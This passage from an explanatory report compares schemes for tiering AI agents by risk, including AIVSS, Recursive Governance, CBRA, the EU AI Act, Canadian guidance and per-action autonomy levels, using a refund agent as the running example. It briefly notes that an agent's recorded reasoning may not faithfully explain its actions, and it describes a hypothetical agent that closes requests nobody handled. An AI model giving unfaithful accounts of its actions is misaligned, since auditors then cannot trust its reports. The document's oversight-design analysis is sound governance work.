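A flaw with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, because the maximum score of 10 is multiplied by 0.67. It therefore cannot be rated high or critical. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so a flaw can be rated high but not critical.

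A score below the base can be reasonable, since a safeguard that keeps attackers away from a flaw makes the flaw less dangerous. OWASP also counts safeguards as "strong" only if the organisation has validated them and they work reliably under real operating conditions. But the assessor's opinion of the safeguards can move a flaw from critical to medium, so this opinion needs at least as much evidence as the ten factor scores together.

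The result also depends on where the assessor counts a safeguard. Suppose the retailer requires an employee to approve everything version 3 does. If the assessor lowers the autonomy score from 1 to 0, the score for the flaw in the order-search program falls from 7.9 to 7.4, which is still high. If the assessor keeps the autonomy score at 1 and counts the approval as partial mitigation, the flaw's score falls to 6.6, which is medium. Doing both gives 6.2. OWASP's definitions allow all three readings, so an organisation that uses AIVSS should choose one and apply it to every agent.

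### What OWASP says about its own numbers

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. Going from 5.0 to 6.0 is not the same increase in harm as going from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores, and to treat flaws in the same band as equally urgent. It adds that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable, although both use the same bands.

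The mitigation factor's lower limit of 0.67 is provisional. OWASP's contributors agreed on it while designing the system, and they intend to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

Relying on bands, as advised, avoids false precision within a band but makes the boundaries more important. For a base of 5.0, a factor sum of 4.0 gives 6.9 (medium) and 4.5 gives 7.2 (high). Two assessors who differ by half a point on one factor, such as whether the logs are complete, could therefore assign different bands.

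The warning also applies to the formula, which subtracts the base score from 10 and takes a percentage of the remainder. This makes sense only if the points on the scale are evenly spaced, and OWASP says they are not.

OWASP is also working on a companion method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It uses a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question and, eventually, what to do. The method needs no arithmetic on ratings, though someone still has to choose the questions.

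### Multiplying autonomy by impact

*Recursive Governance*, which proposes a scheme for banks, scores the agent itself and does not need a known flaw:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm the agent could cause, scored from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, scored from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool scores 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. The highest possible R is 38. The middle tier starts at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5.

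| | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Lowest |
| Version 2 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | Lowest |
| Version 3 | 6 | 5 | 10.5 | 22.2 | Middle |

Version 1 gets 5 for autonomy because nobody reviews its answers, although it scored 0 under AIVSS because it can't change anything. The impact scores for versions 1 and 2 follow the paper's examples. The 6 for version 3 is a guess, but any impact score from 4 to 8 would put version 3 in the middle tier.

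This score multiplies autonomy by impact, so each step up the autonomy scale adds 0.6 points for an agent with an impact of 1 and 6 points for one with an impact of 10. An unsupervised agent that can use only a calculator therefore stays in the lowest tier, whereas ARC's override rules put it in the highest.

The multiplication can also lower scores dangerously. If a person approves every action, A is 1, and R can't exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. An agent that could bankrupt the bank would then be in the lowest tier, however many irreversible tools it had. This might be acceptable if reviewers caught nearly every mistake, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 14% of dangerous commands.

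The impact scale partly counts autonomy a second time. An impact of 5 describes an agent that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, while an impact of 10 describes one that writes directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. If a bank lets its credit agent make decisions instead of recommending them, autonomy rises from 1 to 5 and impact from 5 to 10. Their product rises tenfold, from 5 to 50, although the autonomy scale alone allows only a fivefold increase.

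The paper also claims to prove that "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier". The proof shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which is too few to reach the middle tier by themselves. Tool points can still raise an agent's tier when added to its other points, and seven of the paper's 17 example agents would be in a lower tier without them. One of the seven, which standardises market data, scores 14.4 from impact and autonomy. Giving it just four tools that read internal data would bring it to the 15.2 needed for the middle tier.

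The only test in the paper is a simulation of those 17 invented agents. One agent fails, and the simulation blocks the six that depend on it and leaves the other ten running. This shows how the scheme contains a failure but doesn't test whether agents with a high R cause more harm. The simulation assigns the impact and autonomy scores in advance, and the paper acknowledges that a real institution would have to set the cap on tools from its own data.

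### Multiplying everything

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses the simplest formula:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, permission is what the system can read and change, and impact is the most harm that one failure could plausibly cause. The text mentions a five-point scale, but the printed scale runs from 1 to 3, so scores range from 1 to 81. A tool that suggests marketing content gets 1 on every factor and an overall score of 1.

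In the second example, an agent that can change access rules in live systems scores 3, 2, 3 and 3, which the Alliance incorrectly multiplies to 48 instead of 54. No four whole numbers from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The same figure appears in the Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), which previewed the method about two weeks earlier. A secondary account, Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, describes a scale from 1 to 4, with the high tier starting at 25. An organisation that adopts CBRA should therefore write down its own scale and cutoffs before comparing any systems.

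The Alliance favors multiplying the four ratings because small improvements to autonomy or permissions can greatly reduce the total. But the ratings overlap. The Alliance defines impact as the harm possible "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", and it lowers the autonomy rating when an agent's tools have narrow permissions. A single restriction on tools could therefore reduce the ratings for permissions, autonomy and impact. If all three fell from 3 to 2 in a system with a criticality of 3, the score would drop from 81 to 24, or by 70%. The actual risk might fall by more or less than that.

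The Alliance's tier descriptions are more useful than the formula when judging the refund agent. One of its medium-risk examples is a shop's support chatbot that answers customers and issues refunds by itself under preset rules. A mistake might cost money or annoy a customer, but the shop can put it right and the business will survive. This chatbot is close to version 3, which ARC places in the high tier because it can execute transactions. The ratings differ because CBRA starts with the worst plausible outcome, while ARC needs only one feature with the highest score to place an agent in the high tier.

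### The objection to arithmetic on ratings

A rating of 3 for autonomy means more autonomy than a rating of 2, but not one and a half times as much. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones, who created the FAIR method of analysing cyber risk, accepts simple rating scales but objects to multiplying them.

The numbers assigned to each level can determine which agent ranks as riskier. If autonomy and impact are each scored 1, 2 or 3 and then multiplied, agent A, with an autonomy of 3 and an impact of 1, scores 3. Agent B, with 2 for both, scores 4 and ranks as riskier. If the same three levels are instead numbered 1, 2 and 5, A scores 5 and B still scores 4, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

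Adding has the same weakness. A and B tie at 4 with the original numbers, but after the relabelling A scores 6 and B scores 4. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) uses a weighted average of four ratings from 1 to 3 and proposes mandatory controls for any system that averages 2.5 or more. Each bank can choose its own weights, but raising a rating from 1 to 2 still adds as much to the average as raising it from 2 to 3.

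The chosen numbers also rest on an unstated assumption about how many errors human reviewers catch. *Recursive Governance* raises autonomy from 1 to 5 when review is removed. By the earlier formula, 1/(1 − c), that increase would be right if reviewers caught 80% of errors. CBRA's increase from 1 to 3 would be right if they caught 67%. If they caught 14%, the correct multiplier would be about 1.2. An organisation that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can use it to calculate the multiplier instead.

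Risk analysts have made similar objections to the risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings of likelihood and severity. Tony Cox's "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", as summarised by Julian Talbot (2018), argues that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It also argues that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Talbot still defends matrices as a quick way to discuss risks in a workshop. RiskTemplate (2026) attributes similar findings to Hubbard and Evans's *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), including reversed rankings when people multiply ordinal ratings.

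Suppose the retailer divides likelihoods from 0% to 100% and losses up to $1 million into equal thirds, rated 1, 2 and 3:

| | Chance in a year | Loss | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 35% | $350,000 | 2 × 2 | 4 | $122,500 |
| Agent D | 30% | $1 million | 1 × 3 | 3 | $300,000 |

Agent D has more than twice the expected loss but the lower score. Cox found that such errors can make a matrix worse than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that likely failures tend to be mild and severe failures rare. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, emphasizes this case.

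That pattern may be common, because sensible organisations give the most autonomy to the agents that can do the least damage. Dayos, for example, lets its agent reset passwords on its own but does not let it make security changes. In the invented inventory in *Recursive Governance*, however, impact and autonomy mostly rise together, so its agents are easier to rank than real ones may be.

### Does a ranking need real measurements?

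Defenders of scores can reply that assigning tiers only requires ranking systems by risk. A retailer can decide that version 3 needs a closer review than version 1 without knowing whether it is three or ten times as risky. Version 3 scores at least as high as version 1 on every AIVSS factor, so its overall score will be higher under any weights and any numbers that preserve the order of the levels.

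This reply works only when one agent scores at least as high as the other on every measure. If two agents were rated at random, that would happen about 38% of the time on CBRA's four scales and about 3.5% of the time on AIVSS's ten factors. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the true shares are probably higher, but many comparisons will still depend on the weights. One such comparison is between the overnight fraud checker, which reads every customer's records unsupervised, and version 2, which can issue a refund only with approval.

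Even a correct ranking can lead to poor spending decisions. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list may not give the greatest reduction in risk when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the retailer can afford two of these three safeguards:

- A cap on refunds would prevent $1,000 of losses a month.
- A ban on refunds to new cards would prevent $900, but mostly from the same frauds.
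- A limit on access to customer records would prevent $500 of unrelated losses.

The first two rank highest, but together they might prevent only $1,100, while the first and third would prevent $1,500.

Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple linear scores can outperform intuition, provided someone has checked their predictions against what happened. Checking an agent score this way would mean recording it before deployment and later comparing it with losses from the agent. The simulation in *Recursive Governance* can't provide that evidence, and the Cloud Security Alliance supports its formula with examples rather than outcome data.

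Until such evidence exists, an assessor can at least test whether a result depends on the chosen numbers. For the flaw in the order-search program, doubling the weight of autonomy and tools changes version 1's AIVSS score from 6.0 to 5.8 and version 3's from 7.9 to 8.2. Each version stays in its original band, so the assessor can be fairly comfortable with the result. If a reasonable change of weights moves either version to another band, the assessor should set the score aside and examine what would happen if that agent failed.

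## How laws and official guidance treat autonomy

An organisation can change its own scoring rules but not the law's risk categories. The best-known legal categories are in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It permits high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, but imposes detailed requirements on the companies that make and use them. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be identified as AI, and the Act imposes no requirements on minimal-risk systems.

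The Act's definition of an AI system covers machines that operate "with varying levels of autonomy", but autonomy has little direct effect on a system's risk level, which depends mainly on what the system is for.

### Classification by intended use

A system can be high-risk through product safety law, for example as a safety component of a machine that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that automation and convenience alone do not count as safety functions. An agent that only reduces the human effort needed to run a machine is therefore not a safety component on that ground.

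The other route matters more for office agents. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. If a use isn't on the list, this route doesn't apply, however autonomous the agent is.

The "provider", usually the company that develops the system, determines its intended use through instructions, sales material and technical documents. In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission argues that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so "has no effect on the classification" of a system with a listed use. A system that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk even if a case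 handler makes the decision.

Most of the tier schemes described earlier would give that system a lower autonomy score because of the case handler. A good argument for the EU's approach is that many reviewers catch few errors, so a law that lowered a system's class for any approval step would reward steps that prevent little harm. The drawback is that removing a careful reviewer doesn't raise the class. Once a system is classed as high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight.

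### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems with a listed use have little influence on anyone's fate. Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class if its provider intends it to do any of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
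- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A provider needs to meet only one condition to qualify for the exemption and does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or performance at work.

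Human involvement can matter here, but only as evidence that the system's task really is narrow or preparatory. A provider can't obtain the exemption just by adding an approval step. The Commission's examples from public benefits offices show where it draws the line:

| What the system does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility, even though a person decides |
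| Flags applications that may be fraudulent, for a person to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Gives a case handler facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It supplies facts without evaluating them, and the case handler must review them |
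| Translates applications | Exempt | The translation is necessary but doesn't decide the case |
| Sends each application to the right official | Not a listed use | It doesn't assess eligibility |

Write access makes no difference to these results. The chatbot that answers legal questions is high-risk even though it changes no records. A system that scans visa documents and files them in fixed folders can be exempt, although it writes to the record system without human approval. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents or labelled some of them "less useful", because that could affect the decision. Legal classification in these cases depends on a system's influence over people's rights, whereas a tool-based scheme classifies an agent by what it can alter, delete or send.

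Providers assess their own systems and have an interest in concluding that an exemption applies. To guard against this, the Act requires them to document their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment simplifies registration but keeps both duties. National authorities can request the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

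### Agents made of several parts

The European Commission would treat several modules as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person in one of the listed high-risk uses. This would keep providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless. The Commission explicitly applies the same rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

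Suppose a benefits office connects three agents. One translates applications, another summarises them, and the third ranks the applicants. The first two might each be exempt on their own, but the combination is high-risk because it helps decide who gets benefits. This is close to the cautious method described earlier, in which an assessor grades connected agents as one.

Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk class still depends on its purpose. The three retail agents that could together publish customers' orders would remain outside the high-risk class, because running a help page isn't a listed use. A data leak could break data protection law, but it wouldn't change the system's class.

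One sentence in the draft can be read as denying the exemption to every part of any agentic system, whatever the system is for. Elsewhere, the Commission denies it only to parts that jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and keeps it for separable parts that don't feed into the decision. The narrower reading fits the rest of the Act better. The ambiguous sentence also cites the wrong paragraph, so it may just be careless drafting. Even so, a provider that relies on the narrower reading takes some legal risk until the Commission settles the wording.

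### Agents sold for almost any purpose

Classifying an agent by its intended use is straightforward if it handles refunds, but much harder if it can operate any website or program. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. The whole system would then be high-risk. Excluding the screening of job applicants in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements show the agent doing it.

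Tools can therefore affect the legal class indirectly. An agent that can only look up orders couldn't plausibly assess a visa application, but one that controls a browser and reads documents could. Giving an agent more tools makes more of the listed uses feasible, so the provider has to be more careful about which ones to exclude.

Applied strictly, this rule could put many general agents in the high-risk class, even copies used only to book restaurants. Providers will probably respond by clearly excluding the listed uses in all their material. This would keep their products out of the class without changing what the agents can do, and would leave more of the responsibility with customers. A retailer that bought such an agent to handle refunds and then used it to screen job applicants could take on the provider's legal duties.

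### Dates and legal force

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The EU's amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

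The Commission's guidelines also appeared to still be in draft in early December. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will probably influence the national authorities that enforce it.

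Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems, including agents, so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* adds that people must be told at the start of the first interaction, and that agents that deal only with other machines are exempt.

### A separate route for models

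The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no special category for agents. The rules for AI systems cover the whole agent, and separate rules cover the general-purpose model inside it, such as a large language model. Autonomy has a more direct role in the rules for models.

The strictest class for models is "systemic risk". According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designation:

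- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- test results and capabilities, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users.

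Annex XIII does not weight these criteria, and the Commission has to make an overall assessment. In its guidance on agents, the Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". This probably matters most for models below the computing threshold, because the law already presumes that models above it have high-impact capabilities. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation might still fall into the strictest class if it could carry out long tasks on its own.

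Tool access is an awkward criterion for classifying a model, because companies other than its developer decide which tools to connect to it. Versions 1 and 3 of the retailer's refund agent could run on the same model, although only version 3 can pay out money. Designating the model would give its developer new duties but would not change either version's risk class.

Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can fulfil these duties. The code is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. According to the European Commission, several parts of that chapter require developers to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Unlike following an official standard, following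 the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

### Developers' capability thresholds

The leading AI companies also have safety frameworks, which tighten safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, a company might commit to restricting access to a model, or to guarding its files more closely, once tests indicate that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Thresholds can also cover dangerous kinds of autonomy, such as the ability to carry out AI research without people.

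Like tier elevation, these frameworks apply stricter controls when a model reaches a threshold. But in Zheng and colleagues' terms, the thresholds concern a model's capability, not the permission a customer gives it. A model that crosses a threshold gets the same safeguards whether a retailer uses it to answer questions or to pay refunds.

Neither kind of control can replace the other. A company's safeguards against biological weapons won't stop a refund agent from paying the wrong customer, and a $200 cap on refunds won't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Developers can also revise the thresholds they set for themselves, whereas a legal threshold binds a company even if it would prefer a different one.

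### Canada's guide and directive

Canada's federal government gives its departments advice specifically about agents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy, using the example of a meeting:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1, assistive | Suggests times; a person chooses one and sends the invitations |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval |
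| 3, high autonomy | Schedules the meeting after a general instruction, logs its actions and notifies the user |
| 4, adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person |

The guide warns that risk and opportunity both increase with autonomy. However, it uses levels of autonomy to explain what agents are, and does not set separate controls for each one. Its recommendations depend more on what an agent is doing at the time.

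They are based on two principles. "Bounded autonomy" means tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions, and a plain label, such as "draft only," so staff know what it can do. "Recoverability" means staff can stop the agent and return to a safe state, and the agent cannot alter the log of its actions. Where staff can't undo an action, the guide recommends previews, human approval and a legal review of whether to use an agent at all.

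A hypothetical case from the guide shows how an agent's real permissions can be wider than its label suggests. A department wants an agent only to draft replies and route requests from the public, but in its software some of these steps automatically mark a request as closed. During a busy period, the agent closes requests that nobody has dealt with. A reviewer who checks only the agent's list of tools might miss this, because closing a request is a side effect of an ordinary action.

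The most specific recommendation is that a person should confirm actions that change a system's state, such as sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating records. The only exception is for actions whose impact is demonstrably low and which staff can trivially reverse. This is similar to the distinction other schemes draw between reading and writing, with a sensible exception for minor edits.

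Taken literally, though, the rule can require many checks that cost more than they save. A $5 refund has a low impact, but staff can't easily get the money back from a stranger, so under the rule a person should confirm it. With the figures used earlier (a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, and a minute of work at $25 an hour), each check would save an average of 4 cents and cost about 42 cents. The guide does say that departments should plan for reviewer fatigue and that an agent's risk may fall if it performs well over time. A department could reasonably set a low payment cap instead of checking each payment.

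Departments must also follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making where it applies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment places each system at one of four impact levels. The level depends on how seriously the decisions affect things such as people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects last, and whether they can be reversed.

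Some of the questions cover whether the system assists or replaces a human decision-maker, so autonomy can raise the score, though it is one consideration among many. Under the directive's main rule on autonomy, the impact level determines how much autonomy a department may allow, rather than the reverse. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher two.

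A department can't treat a system that decides on someone's livelihood as low-risk just because an inattentive official reviews its decisions. It still has to test how many errors its officials catch.

### Australia's guidance and American banks

The Australian Government has added guidance on agents to its technical standard for AI in public agencies. Agencies should choose controls in proportion to how they use agents, from early design to shutdown, but the guidance does not define autonomy tiers. Seven of the 25 new criteria come under a heading about decision points, approvals and other limits on how agents carry out their work, and no other heading has more than four.

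The Australian guidance recommends human oversight, for example with a human on the loop, whereas Canada would have a person confirm most consequential actions beforehand. The two approaches overlap, because Australian agencies should also build approvals into the workflow. But an agency could follow the Australian advice with fewer approvals than under Canada's approach, and would then depend more on people noticing trouble in time. The Australian guidance also calls for readable logs, which help with audits but don't reverse an action such as a payment.

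Banking regulators in the United States left AI agents out of their new guidance on model risk. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued SR 26-2, which covers how banks should manage the risk of errors in their models, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. It replaced most of the guidance in use since 2011. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

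Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, explains that despite the exclusion, banks should use their general risk management practices to decide what controls an agent needs. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

Oddly, specific guidance covers a conventional model that only estimates a borrower's risk but not an agent that could act on the estimate. Regulators have some reason to wait, since detailed rules for agents written in 2024 would already look dated. But for now, banks must decide for themselves whether approval, write access or links between agents should raise a tier. The regulators planned to ask banks and others about their use of agents, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)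 still described that request as planned.

### Class, duties or advice

Only some of these rules let autonomy change an AI system's or model's official class:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What sets the class | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | Intended use | Rarely the class; human oversight is a duty within the high-risk class |
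| EU AI Act, models | Developers of general-purpose models | Capabilities, training compute or designation | Possibly the class, as one criterion for designation |
| Developers' frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Tested capabilities | The safeguards, if autonomous work is one of the capabilities tested |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Impact of the decisions | The score slightly; the class then limits the autonomy allowed |
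| Canada's guide | Nobody; it is advice | No formal classes | Recommended limits and confirmations |
| Australia's guidance | Nobody; it is best practice for agencies | No formal classes | Recommended controls |
| SR 26-2 | Nobody; it has no enforceable standards | How much a model matters to the bank | Nothing, because agents are outside its scope |

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance, like the Canadian and Australian advice. Official guidance on agents therefore emphasises autonomy, while the binding rules for the systems themselves are based mostly on purpose or impact. An organisation that copied the EU's classes into its own tier scheme would comply with the law but learn little about which of its agents could do the most damage.

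One explanation is that a law needs categories that courts can apply to many companies. A provider can state a system's intended use in writing before selling it, but the system's autonomy can change whenever a customer clicks "don't ask again". The EU also wrote its list to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Mistaken refunds seldom threaten any of these, though several hundred would hurt the retailer.

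### Classifying version 3

ARC puts version 3 of the refund agent in the high tier, but under the EU AI Act it is not high-risk, because refunding shop purchases isn't a use listed in Annex III. Removing the employee who approved payments in version 2 doesn't change this. The retailer must still make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

An agent that grants, reduces or reclaims unemployment benefit for a public authority is high-risk, with or without an approval step, because that use is listed. The European Commission does not count tax remission as a benefit, so an agent that only waived taxes would fall outside this category even if it handled larger sums.

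Canada's directive binds federal departments, not shops. Suppose a department used version 3 to refund cancelled campsite bookings:

| | Refunds for goods or campsites | Decisions on disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk, with or without approval | High-risk, with or without approval |
| Canada's directive | Probably one of the lower two levels, so the agent may decide alone | Probably one of the higher two, so a person must make the final decision |
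| Canada's guide | A person should confirm payments unless they are trivially reversible | The same, with extra caution about fairness and legal authority |

For campsites, the Canadian directive would probably allow version 3, while the Canadian guide recommends something closer to version 2. The department could lawfully choose version 3, but it would need a good reason, such as a low cap on payments and evidence that the agent makes few mistakes.

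The EU's high-risk rules could still apply to the retailer, because Annex III covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If the retailer kept version 2 and used a second AI system to judge how well each employee checks refunds, that second system could be high-risk even though the agent that handles the money is not.

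## What a higher tier requires and when an agent is classified again

Putting version 3 of the refund agent in a high tier doesn't make it any safer. The improvement has to come from the controls that the tier requires. Here are the lists that Liu and colleagues give for ARC and Stanford University gives for its own systems:

| Tier | ARC's examples | Stanford's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, audit logs, basic human supervision | A self-deployment checklist, users who know good practice, an owner who reassesses the system as it changes |
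| Medium or moderate | Limits on the model's behaviour, an off switch, closer monitoring | All of the above, plus regular monitoring, accuracy tests, a feedback channel and a person who handles problems |
| High | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, perhaps board approval | All of the above, plus human oversight, a data risk assessment, a yearly review, a tested off switch and notice to the data's owner |

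Stanford also requires a named on-call owner for every external-facing agent, whatever its tier. The controls reduce different parts of the risk:

| Control | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The time staff need to trace and repair an error | The error itself, and any error in a log nobody reads |
| Named owner | The chance that everyone ignores a warning | Problems that produce no warning |
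| Narrower permissions | The damage from any mistake or attack | Mistakes within the permissions |
| Approval points | The chance that a bad action goes ahead | Whatever the reviewer misses |
| Live monitoring | The time a fault goes unnoticed | Harm done before the alert |
| Tested shutdown | The time a known fault continues | Payments already made |
| Outside validation | Faults that the developers missed or preferred not to find | Faults introduced after the test |

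Several of these controls work only together. Suppose a change to the returns policy leads version 3 to pay 100 wrong refunds a day at $50 each. If an accountant notices after 30 days, the retailer has lost $150,000. If an alert reaches someone who stops the agent on the first day, the loss is at most $5,000. But if the off switch fails and engineers need two more days to stop the payments, the loss rises to $15,000.

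The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) advises organisations to test, in the environment where the agent will run, whether they can pause it, withdraw its access and reverse its changes. It also separates the on-call owner, who supervises the agent, from a risk owner, who approves its authority. The two may disagree about whether to stop a profitable agent, so the organisation should agree in advance who makes that decision.

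### When the task limits the autonomy

Autonomy can raise an agent's tier, but the risk of a task can also limit how much autonomy an agent gets. Dayos took the second approach with its internal IT requests, as IMDA describes:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Proposes a solution, which the person who asked confirms or rejects; no engineer takes part |
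| 30% | Failed connections between programs, corrections to accounting categories | Checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a cross-section of the requests in the first group. Dayos plans to reconsider the last group as safeguards improve.

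The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos set the boundaries between the groups correctly. Access requests may not belong in the first group, because someone given access by mistake could read confidential files for two weeks before the audit. The auditor also relies partly on the agent's recorded reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain its actions. Checking who received access would be more reliable.

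Classification can become circular when an agent's controls determine its tier and its tier determines its controls. Removing approval raises the tier, the higher tier requires approval, and restoring approval lowers the tier again. One way to avoid this is to grade the task as if nobody were supervising it, use that grade to limit the agent's autonomy, and then choose controls for the autonomy that remains. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and won't enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while an agent runs.

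### Classifying actions instead of systems

A single tier for version 3 puts looking up an order in the same class as paying out money. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. The matrix has one row for each risky workflow, listing the permitted autonomy, the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can intervene, the remaining risk, and the events or date that will reopen the decision. Such records are often missing. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 39% of organisations used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

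In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each one of five levels:

- **Manual:** a person does the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends and a person acts.
- **Supervised:** the AI acts after a person approves.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
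- **Independent:** the AI acts and a person audits it afterwards.

The retailer could grade version 3 like this:

| Action | Worst likely mistake | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Reveals another customer's address | Independent, if the database returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Write "refunded" on an order | Corrupts the stock figures | Independent, with a daily comparison against payments |
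| Send an email | Makes a false promise | Conditional: standard messages only |
| Spend money on a refund | Pays a fraudster | Conditional: up to $200, with approval above that |
| Delete a customer's record | Loses it permanently | Manual |

This approach focuses people's attention on the actions that need it. It also lets an agent do more without approval after improvements that wouldn't change its ARC tier. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. If it deletes them permanently, a person should approve each deletion. If it moves them to a quarantine folder, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The retailer could similarly hold each refund for a day before paying it, although customers would have to wait.

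However, grading actions separately can miss dangerous combinations such as the lethal trifecta, so the retailer still needs a grade for the whole system. That grade should determine what data the agent can reach and how much it can spend in a day. The action levels can then apply within those limits.

### The cost of checking every refund

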